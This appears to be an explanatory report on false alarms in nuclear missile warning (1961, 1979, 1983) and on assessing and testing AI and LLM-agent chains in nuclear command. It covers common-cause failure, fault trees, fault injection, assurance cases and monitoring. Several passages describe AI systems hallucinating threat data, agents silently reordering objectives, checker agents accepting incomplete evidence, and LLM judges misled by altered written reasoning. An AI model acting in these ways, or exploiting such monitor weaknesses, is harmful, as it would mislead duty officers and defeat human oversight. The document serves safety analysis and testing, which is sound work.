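At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, lights on a signal board in Omaha indicated that something had gone wrong with the radars (Fryklund, *4-Minute Nightmare*, Washington Star, April 1962). Officers there informed General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, and tried to reach air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead as well.

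Either an attack was under way or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike. In theory, duplicate circuits made it impossible to lose contact with the radars and the headquarters at the same time. Without waiting for an explanation, General Power ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes, but SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Half of its bomber force was in position 12½ minutes after the order.

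Fryklund blamed a design mistake, saying that the backup lines "all ran together at one point", where the trouble occurred. The Pentagon withheld the exact cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes the break to a single failed AT&T switch in Colorado, and adds that the company had assured the government the circuits were redundant. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* attributes it to an overheated motor at a Colorado relay station. These versions are compatible if the motor and the switch were in the same building.

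The accounts differ more on how the alarm ended. Both later versions say it ended when the crew of a B-52 bomber circling near Thule radioed the station and learned that it was unharmed, but Fryklund doesn't mention a bomber. Phillips also lists a third radar, at Fylingdales in England, among those cut off, but Ray's history shows that it did not begin operating until 1963. A technician who had served at a base in New York State later told Phillips that the order first arrived there as an instruction to fly to targets and bomb, and that a correction came before any aircraft took off. This claim relies on one person's memory, and Fryklund's account of the order contradicts it.

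The connection between NORAD and SAC headquarters was a second shared dependency, separate from the motor. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that Air Force headquarters had rejected a plan to send the radar warnings straight to SAC. SAC received them through NORAD instead, so its radar display and its telephone line to Colorado both relied on that connection. Thule's two long routes protected only the part of the path before it. The officers mistook a single failure for two unlikely ones. Their belief in the backup lines added to the mistake, because a breakdown looked more like an attack when the lines seemed safer.

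The engineers separated the lines, but the same kind of mistake recurred. By 1968, Phillips writes, NORAD had three links with Thule: direct radio, a sensor that would signal a nuclear explosion, and radio relayed by a B-52 on patrol. On 21 January that B-52 caught fire and crashed seven miles offshore with nuclear weapons on board. None detonated, but if one had, the sensor would have signalled an explosion and both radio links would have failed, just as in a successful attack. The links used different technology but shared a location, and the aircraft that relayed one of them also carried the bombs that could have destroyed all three. Phillips adds that the route map the president had approved showed no flights near Thule, so anyone who used it to look for shared dependencies would have missed this one.

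### Putting a number on shared causes

Reactor engineers estimate the effect of common-cause failures with the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's errors that come from a cause it shares with its partner. Let Q be the probability that one sensor gives a false alarm on a given night. The probability that both do is approximately:

P(both) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers nights when the shared cause strikes and both sensors err together. The second covers separate errors that happen to coincide. With an invented false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 for each sensor, the results are:

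| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Probability that both sensors err on the same night |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |

If the systems' false alarms had no shared causes, a double false alarm would happen about once in 2,700 years. If 10% of each system's false alarms came from shared causes, it would happen about once in 27 years.

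An officer who sees both alarms can't tell from the screen whether the sensors are independent, but the answer greatly changes how likely an attack is. Assuming the earlier starting odds of 1 to 100,000 that an attack is under way, and that neither sensor ever misses a real one, two alarms from independent sensors multiply the odds by a million, which makes an attack about 91% likely. With β at 10%, they multiply the odds by about 9,900, which makes an attack only about 9% likely.

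Better sensors may not make double false alarms less frequent. Suppose the manufacturer removes nine tenths of each sensor's separate errors but leaves the shared cause in place. Testing one sensor alone would show its false-alarm rate falling by about four fifths, yet the rate of double false alarms would stay at about 1 in 10,000. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause would not lower that rate much either.

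For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from decades of maintenance records. No comparable public record exists for AI models in warning centres. Radar and infrared sensors rely on different physics, which ought to keep β low for the sensors. This is the argument for dual phenomenology. But if the models that process the two feeds share a base model, the officer needs the β of the two processed reports, which could be much higher. Engineers could estimate it by running both models on the same recorded cases and counting how many of one model's errors the other repeats. The estimate would hold only for the kinds of cases in the recordings.

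### Fault trees and event trees

A dependency map shows what could fail together. Reactor engineers use two kinds of diagram to work out what would follow. The first, a fault tree, starts with the failure and works backwards. The failure at the top might be "the officer reads that independent sources confirm a launch, and there was none". Below it, the analyst joins the possible causes with OR where any one is enough and AND where several must coincide. In the example chain, the language model could write "confirm" without any support, or the radar and the infrared satellite could both give false alarms. The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of faults that would produce the failure. The language model's mistake is a set of one. The two false alarms are a set of two, unless both sensors rely on the same clock or relay station, where a single fault could cause both.

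An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose applying both methods, which come from reactor safety, to AI in nuclear command. They sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data, or human operators may check it against the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data becomes the basis for strike recommendations.

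Suppose that in this tree the hallucination happens once a year, the redundant systems miss it 1 time in 100, and the operators miss it 1 time in 50. A false strike recommendation then appears once in 5,000 years (1/100 × 1/50 per year). If the redundant systems share a base model with the one that hallucinated, and therefore miss half of its hallucinations, a false recommendation appears once a century (1/2 × 1/50 per year). An analyst has to estimate each probability in the tree on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed, and can't do that properly without knowing what the safeguards share.

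Saltini and Pan want states to agree on a limit for the final number, such as an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10 million a year. US reactor regulators began to use such methods after a 1975 study of reactor accidents. By 1986 they had a benchmark of less than 1 large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. A limit of this kind lets the designer choose how to meet it. The regulators illustrate this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or by an automatic device. Saltini and Pan prefer such a limit to a rule that a human must stay in the loop, because that rule doesn't limit the risk.

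Analysts can't assign a probability to an interaction they haven't thought of. The loop in which the fusion model and the detection model kept raising each other's threat estimates would appear in an event tree only if an analyst had imagined it. Experience can't check the total risk estimate either, because a state would need about 30 million years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year. An event tree drawn in October 1961 from AT&T's assurances would have shown a small risk of losing every line at once.

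Saltini and Pan accept part of this, acknowledging that the methods handle human and organisational causes badly and that regulators therefore kept some fixed requirements and layers of backup. They also say that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile even then, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

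The trees are useful for comparing designs, because an analyst can show that separating two cables removes a single point of failure without knowing how often cables break. They provide weaker support for a treaty limit. A limit of 1 in 10 million requires an absolute figure, and that figure leaves out the unknown interactions. A state that met the limit on paper could end up with the same false sense of security that Saltini and Pan see in promises of human control.

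### Analysing control instead of failure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as a control problem, without using probabilities or assuming that any part has broken. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it for too long. Finally, they work out why a controller might make each of these errors, for example because its picture of the situation was wrong.

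This method suits the loop between the two models better than a fault tree. The command "lower the detection threshold for this region" is dangerous when the fusion model's estimate already rests on earlier detections from the detection model, because the extra detections will then look like new evidence. The remedy is a rule that the fusion model must not raise its estimate based on detections that appeared only because it had lowered the threshold. Analysts can identify this hazard without guessing how often it would occur.

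Applied to SAC in 1961, STPA would have focused on Power's order to the bombers. The order is risky if he gives it because feedback has stopped, when the cause is a broken line. That risk points to a need for a way to reach the radars without going through Colorado. The B-52 provided one, if the later accounts are right. But STPA would not necessarily have found the relay station. A control diagram shows that information passes from one headquarters to another but not by what physical route, so two arrows can represent lines that run through the same building. The analysts would also need a map of the routes. STPA also doesn't rank dangerous commands by likelihood, so for a network of 250 systems it could produce a very long list with little indication of which to fix first.

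### Who would do the work

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where to use AI in NC3. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has asked for related work, including a yearly assessment of NC3's resilience to cyberattack and an independent review of the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system.

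The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard specific to AI. STRATCOM would write it with the Pentagon's policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions, observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on both the model and its operators. AI used for early warning and decision support would face stricter oversight than AI used for tasks such as modeling how warheads age.

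The memo cites General Cotton's call for research on cascading risks, but its list of risks, which it describes as incomplete, omits shared causes of failure. Two models could each pass the tests it describes and still fail at the same time for the same reason. One way to find such shared causes would be to require every contractor to declare the base model, training data, suppliers and time source behind its product. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office could then compare the declarations, which no single contractor can do.

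## Testing the assembled system before it is used

Comparing contractors' declarations can show that two models share a supplier or a base model, but testers have to run the models to learn how they will behave once connected. They usually do this in stages.

### Staged testing

In the example chain, testers would begin with the components. They would give the detection model recorded images of launches, fires and clouds, and compare its labels with the known answers. In integration tests, they would connect it to the fusion model and check that detections arrive complete and in the right order. Finally, they would run the whole chain with duty officers reading the summaries. Component tests are easy to run, and when one fails the testers know where to look, whereas a failure in the whole chain could have begun at any link. Testers therefore do as much of the testing as they can in the early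 stages, and use the later ones to check what each new connection adds.

This saves work only if a part behaves the same way in the network as it did alone. Richard and colleagues give two conditions for inferring the system's behaviour from tests of its parts. A component's test results must remain a reliable guide to its behaviour after integration, and testers must be able to work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts and their specified interactions. Suppose the language model correctly summarises 4,995 of 5,000 estimates that engineers wrote for the test. In the chain, the estimates come from the fusion model, which sometimes appends a list of alternative explanations that the engineers never included. The 99.9% score is still accurate for the engineers' estimates, but it doesn't measure how well the language model summarises estimates with these lists. The inference can also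 fail through any of the four pathways from propagation to configuration.

### Eight assumptions behind the usual tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and found eight, which fall into four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

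| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Possible behaviour falls into classes that testers can sample | Agents compose new actions during a run |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | Tools and agents can join after certification |
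| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences can grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | The parts and their interactions predict the whole | Agents interact through text they write during the run |
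| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can step in | Opacity, speed and delegation make both harder |

One of their scenarios shows the trouble with sampling. A system that allocates forces proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases by type would file both under "unit reassignment" and might sample only the first.

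The assumption about objectives matters more for diagnosis. If a planning agent moves a task down its list, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The output is the same either way, so an investigator may not be able to tell from it whether there was a fault.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that their review has limits. They used only public sources, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, and formal documents contain little about what experienced testers do informally. They inferred the weakening from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods, without running operational trials. The inference looks strongest for repeatability, because civilian researchers have measured large differences between runs of the same task. How large the differences would be in a military network remains unknown.

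### How many tests are enough

Even a stable system needs a lot of testing if failures have to be rare. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

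(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, about 47,000 are needed. At a minute each, 30,000 automated runs take three weeks. If a duty officer takes part for 20 minutes per run, they take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one crew.

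Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a chain that assessed 100 heat sources a day would make a mistake every 100 days on average. Tests can establish that rate only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand variations on 50 recorded launches contain far less information than 30,000 separate events, and nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack.

Settings create a second problem of scale. Suppose a network has ten components, each with one setting, such as software version or sensitivity, that has four possible values. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. In combinatorial testing, engineers choose a small set of tests that together include every combination of values for each small group of settings, such as each pair. The ten components form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test of the whole network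 covers 45 of these, one for each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

This also helps with later fault-finding. If every failed test had the same pair of settings and no passing test had it, that pair is a likely cause. But a fault may need three conditions. For example, a false track might appear only when the sensor is in its sensitive mode, the fusion model accepts single-frame detections, and the model's memory already lists a launcher nearby. There are 7,680 combinations of three settings, and 30 tests can cover at most 3,600, so they would miss more than half.

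Combinatorial testing assumes that a few conditions together are enough to trigger most faults. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this assumption for networks of agents. The method also needs a list of settings to combine, and the contents of an agent's memory or the wording of its messages are hard to reduce to a few options.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers introduce a known fault and see where its effects appear. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method on messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs. The agents worked on 100 tasks, including web shopping, website administration and software repair. An interceptor dropped, delayed, shortened or altered one kind of message. In clean runs, the messages passed through the same interceptor unchanged, so the researchers could separate the effect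 of the fault from failures that would have happened anyway.

The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The failure rate is this high partly because some tasks required the expected evidence to arrive as well as a correct answer. In one failed run, the answer was correct, but three required pieces of evidence were lost on the way to the checking agent, which accepted the message anyway.

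Failures like that one, with no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong, made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records. The share was 76.2% when the interceptor removed part of a message's content, and zero when it stopped the final evidence from arriving. *AgentCheck* (2026), which alters the responses agents get from their tools, showed a similar contrast. Across five agent configurations, agents passed about 92% of tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but only about 48% of those in which it returned poor data. A warning centre would therefore be wise to test for incomplete reports at least as thoroughly as for missing ones.

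Zhou and colleagues also ran 3,600 tests with faults in the underlying network. A fixed delay appeared to the receiving agent as a late message in 58.3% of cases and as a timeout in 41.7%. Timeouts could also come from lost data, a broken connection or several other causes. Investigators can use such tests to list the possible causes of each symptom, but they usually won't be able to identify a single cause from the symptom alone.

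The arrangement of the agents strongly affected how often runs with faults succeeded. In one layout, evidence went directly to the deciding agent as well as through the checker, and 53.0% of these runs succeeded, compared with about 3% in the two layouts without the direct path. This advantage almost disappeared when the fault occurred before the evidence existed. The experiment's design also favored the direct path, because the copy it carried was sent before the interceptor could tamper with it. In a real network, both paths might run through the same relay station.

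Testing the assembled system may help diagnosis most by giving staff practice at finding faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that marks each injected fault in the trace, at the step it affected. Testers could hide those marks, give the rest of the trace to the staff who would investigate a real failure, and count how often the staff found the right step. A result of 8 out of 20, for example, would show the force how well its staff can locate faults, which accuracy scores do not measure.

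Testers can inject only faults they have thought of. Larwood and colleagues suggest a way to think of more while the system is still being designed. For every exchange between a person and a machine, analysts ask a fixed set of questions, such as whether a small change in the input could cause a large change in the output. They then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an invented air traffic example, they trace an incomprehensible recommendation to two possible causes, data at the edge of what the system was built for and a landing sequence that keeps changing. Richard and colleagues propose using the 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues found as another checklist. Both approaches help testers think of more faults, but neither would reliably reveal a kind of interaction nobody has seen before.

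### Run-to-run variance

Testers can learn little from injecting a fault unless they know how the system behaves without one. They can establish a baseline by running the same scenario many times, with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the steps and results vary.

An investigator will later need that baseline to work out how many test runs a repair requires. Suppose the example chain gives a false warning in 10% of runs of a certain scenario. An engineer replaces the fusion model, runs the scenario ten times and sees no false warning. Even if the replacement did nothing, that would happen 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The engineer needs 29 runs without a false warning to bring that probability below 5%.

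Published experiments often use small baselines. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which tested agents with two bits flipped in a model's weights, used 8 to 13 clean runs per task and 15 to 25 runs with a fault. Those numbers are reasonable for averages over its 218 tasks but weak for any single task. If ten clean runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

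A baseline also won't reveal a fault that is always present. If the fusion model counts the same report three times in every run, its output will be steady but wrong. An average can hide one unstable step in an otherwise steady run. Some monitoring tools update their baseline as they go, so slow deterioration can become part of the baseline. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed reference as well.

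### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines three things to justify using a system: claims about what must be true, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part for agents. Testers can run every required test and still have no good reason to think the fielded system will behave like the tested one.

Their remedy is to claim less. The public record can't support a claim as broad as "this network is safe for missile warning", but they derive ten narrower claims that testers might support as the methods mature. Four are especially relevant here:

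- The system is fit for a stated role under stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe course of action even if the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect.
- Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.

Stating conditions is an idea partly taken from automated driving, where engineers can list road types, speeds and weather, but a wartime adversary will try to create conditions that aren't on the list. Checking a whole course of action often requires another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Written rules work best when they are specific. In the example chain, software could block the word "confirm" unless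 the estimate lists two kinds of sensor. That would catch a careless summary, but not an estimate that lists the wrong sensors.

None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues left it out because testing it requires experiments with human operators, which the testing practices they reviewed don't provide. Establishing all ten claims therefore doesn't support a promise of human oversight.

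After a failure, a good assurance case gives investigators written premises to check. If one premise is that the radar and infrared reports travel by separate routes, they can inspect those routes. The case won't help with a premise that nobody wrote down, and a confidently worded argument may discourage people from looking for one.

### When old results stop being valid

Test results describe the system as it was when tested, and a software update can make them out of date even if it improves the component. Suppose a new detection model makes fewer mistakes overall but scores gas fires at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The fusion model accepts anything above 0.5, so it now accepts the gas fires, and the warning centre gets more false tracks.

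Adding an agent can cause faults in the assembled system even if that agent passes every test alone. For example, an agent that summarises allied reports might give the fusion model a second copy of a detection it already has. Richard and colleagues support a rule that the assurance case for the whole system be reopened whenever agents are added, removed or reorganised, regardless of a new agent's own test results.

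Accumulated memory is harder to manage because it changes the system without changing any version number, and testers currently wait for a declared change before testing again. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as certified, occasionally give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its outputs with the live system's. If they differ by more than their normal variation, the memory is a likely cause. The copy would also help investigators, because if it repeatedly makes the same mistake as the live system, the memory acquired since certification probably isn't the cause.

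Certification should be reopened after a change to any model, instruction, tool, data source or connection. It should also be reopened when the system's behaviour departs from its baseline, when the operating environment changes, or when the test results reach a preset expiry date. It is hard to decide how much change in behaviour is too much. Richard and colleagues count this among the main unresolved issues, and the thresholds proposed so far have not been validated.

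Full retesting after every change isn't realistic. If the 30,000 runs take three weeks and an update arrives every week, the certificate will never be current. Forces could instead decide beforehand which test results will remain valid after which changes. US regulators already let makers of medical devices plan a limited range of modifications in advance, and Richard and colleagues suggest adopting this approach. The dependency map would then show which components are downstream of a change and need retesting. Where components feed back into one another, that could be most of the network.

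### American and British guidance

The most specific American requirements are in DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems and applies to missile defence as well as ordinary purchases. Testers must evaluate an AI model as part of the system, including its interaction with other components and with the people who use it. If a system has several models, they must consider each one and the combined outcome. They must also characterise emergent behaviour and keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Programme managers must set criteria for further testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in design or environment that may require it.

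These rules address much of what staged testing can miss, but the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. In the example chain, it would cover a conventionally trained detection model but not the language model that writes the summary, and it doesn't explain how to judge the combined outcome of a chain that contains both. The exclusion probably still applies, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which lists major policy updates, shows no replacement for the manual's parent instruction in entries up to April 2026.

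Two 2025 guidebooks from the US Department of Defense (DoD) go further, but they are only advisory. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* lists emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the areas that developers should test early. The other, on autonomous systems, recommends assurance cases, continuous testing and certification for particular tasks. The rules may also change. The Government Accountability Office has recommended giving testers a say in acquisition strategies, including the use of digital twins, which are detailed software models of a system. As of March 2026, DoD planned to revise its test policies.

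The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2024, updated January 2026) warns that routine live testing of connected systems will become "prohibitively expensive". It proposes combining simulation, trials on ranges and data from systems in the field throughout a system's life. The ministry also expects some software to need updates within minutes or hours, which would leave no time for a long series of trials. These proposals are not yet binding, as the accompanying notice, *Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE)* (2024), offers the initiatives "without prejudice or commitment". The ministry's directive on AI is a separate document, JSP 936.

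## Judging a missile warning within minutes

However thoroughly a force tests its network, a duty officer will eventually face a warning that no test covered, with no time to look for a fault. Diagnosis then means deciding whether to believe the warning before anyone knows why it appeared, and an officer can correctly reject a false warning without knowing its cause.

### The order of the checks

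Warning sensors produce false indications partly because engineers make them sensitive enough not to miss a launch. In 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about signals and sensor changes, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee). Officers therefore assessed a possible threat more than once a week on average, and none turned out to be an attack.

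The officer begins with the health of the sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes how NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites as soon as a detection arrived. Crews there knew whether their equipment was behaving normally, and the operator of a Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles from submarines, also reported how far he or she trusted the detection. The communication lines needed checking too, so NORAD constantly sent filler messages to show that they were open. (In June 1980 a fault in the equipment that sent these messages itself caused false alerts.)

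The officer next looks for dual phenomenology, which is confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle. American officers took no significant action until a second source had verified the first, except when one source gave strong early evidence. The officer also has to know when the second sensor could first have detected the missile, because a radar not detecting it before then is no evidence against an attack. Hart and Goldwater expected the satellites to detect a launch first, the Pave Paws radars to pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and the northern radars to pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that.

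The second sensor can also reassure leaders after the first one raises a false alarm. In January 1995 a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russian radars like an American Trident missile, and its path might have been the start of an attack meant to blind those radars. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, conclude that Russia's satellites almost certainly reassured its leaders by showing that no missiles had left the American silos. The satellites could not watch the oceans in the same way, which may explain why the alert lasted about ten minutes.

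The third check compares the data that different sites receive. In 1980 the satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its analysis. If NORAD's analysis shows missiles and the direct data do not, the fault is probably in the processing or the communications.

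Officers then confer. In 1980 there were three levels of conference: a missile display conference for the duty officers, a threat assessment conference for more senior people, and a missile attack conference that included the president. No missile attack conference had ever taken place when Hart and Goldwater reported, but there were four threat assessment conferences from January 1979 to June 1980. One of these concerned real missiles. The sensors had worked correctly, but there was no attack. Soviet forces had launched several missiles from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House record at the National Security Archive shows that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

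Political context comes last, because it can show only how surprising an attack of that kind would be at that moment, not whether a missile is in the air.

### NORAD, 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters and both Pentagon command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. SAC's screens showed it too. One summary at the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

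The fullest official account of the 1979 NORAD false alarm is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded by White House aide William Odom (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Because the data came from a test scenario, it looked like an attack, and checking the screen for odd patterns would have helped little.

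Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from sensors. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The early-warning satellites and their links were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. This was strong evidence against an attack, because working sensors should already have detected one. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without the president.

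Accounts differ on how long the episode lasted. *Defensive Watch* says that NORAD needed only three minutes to realise and correct the error. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to become confident there was no attack. These figures fit Brown's if the conference reached its judgement before NORAD gave its formal assessment. The National Security Archive's summary instead says that NORAD concluded at the eighth minute that an attack was under way. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, in which officers had already ruled out an attack and saw no need for a missile attack conference.

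Accounts also differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Kimball (2019) says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and Forden says that missile crews received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Crews could have received a warning without an order to raise their alert, which would make Forden's account consistent with Brown's, but Kimball's would still conflict with Brown's.

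The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems likelier, because the November warning appeared shortly before 9 a.m.

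The cause of the false alarm remains partly unexplained. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. By its account, software for testing NORAD's computers somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure. The officers did not need to know the cause to reject the warning within minutes, and the main remedy did not depend on it either. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility, which kept test data off the live computers.

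Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had corrected the error before it spread dangerously. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse. The March 1980 launches make the first possibility realistic. The satellites would have detected real missiles, and officers would have had to notice that a few launches did not match a display showing hundreds.

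### Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's early-warning satellites had only recently entered service when they signaled an American attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that monitored them. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the command post lit up with the word "launch". Petrov later said the team was close to panic and there was no time to think about starting a world war (Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015)).

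The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). A minute later it reported a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

The satellites watched the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The long path through the air normally dimmed light reflected from the ground. That night the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom, Montana, were in line. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor, and that the computer counted more launches as other clouds caught the light. They reconstructed this from orbits and physics, and it is not an official finding, though Soviet engineers later added a satellite that watched the same fields from another angle.

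Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He expected the United States to begin a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. A separate group of operators reported no missiles. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed suspiciously clean. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. He felt relief only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

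The ground radars could not at first have confirmed or ruled out an attack. Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning time at 15 minutes, compared with about 30 for the satellites, so the radars would have detected nothing for the first quarter of an hour of a real attack. The separate operators' report, together with Petrov's expectations about how a war would start, was the check that worked. The BBC calls these operators a satellite radar group, whereas Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says that Petrov checked for visual confirmation. Their report had no formal weight because the protocol required a decision based on the computer's output.

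Petrov's reasoning from the number of apparent launches could have failed on another night. Forden notes that the Soviet Union might have responded differently if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. The political context also made the false warning more believable, because NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

Accounts conflict on whether Petrov reported the alarm. Forden says that Petrov refused to pass it on. The BBC says both that he decided not to report the launches and that he called headquarters about a malfunction. Podvig writes that Petrov told the higher command centre the alarm was false. Forden and colleagues add that the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically. It seems most plausible that Petrov's superiors knew of the alarm and that he advised them not to believe it.

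It is more doubtful that Petrov's judgement prevented a nuclear war. The BBC calls a retaliatory strike almost certain, but Podvig's account of Soviet procedure contradicts this. A validated alarm could have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Records are sparse and much of Podvig's evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, but it suggests that Petrov's judgement was one safeguard among several.

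### What agreement between sensors is worth

How far officers should trust two agreeing sensors depends on how often both are wrong together and on how likely an attack was to begin with. Let p be the probability of an attack on a given night and f the probability that both sensors raise a false alarm on a night without one. If both sensors always detect a real attack, the probability that a double alarm is real is:

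P(attack | both alarms) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p is 1 in 100,000, the result is about 91% when joint false alarms occur on 1 night in a million and about 9% when they occur on 1 night in 10,000, as in the beta-factor example.

Political context enters through p. Suppose a crisis makes an attack a hundred times likelier:

| Probability of an attack that night | If joint false alarms are 1 in 1,000,000 | If joint false alarms are 1 in 10,000 |
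|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |

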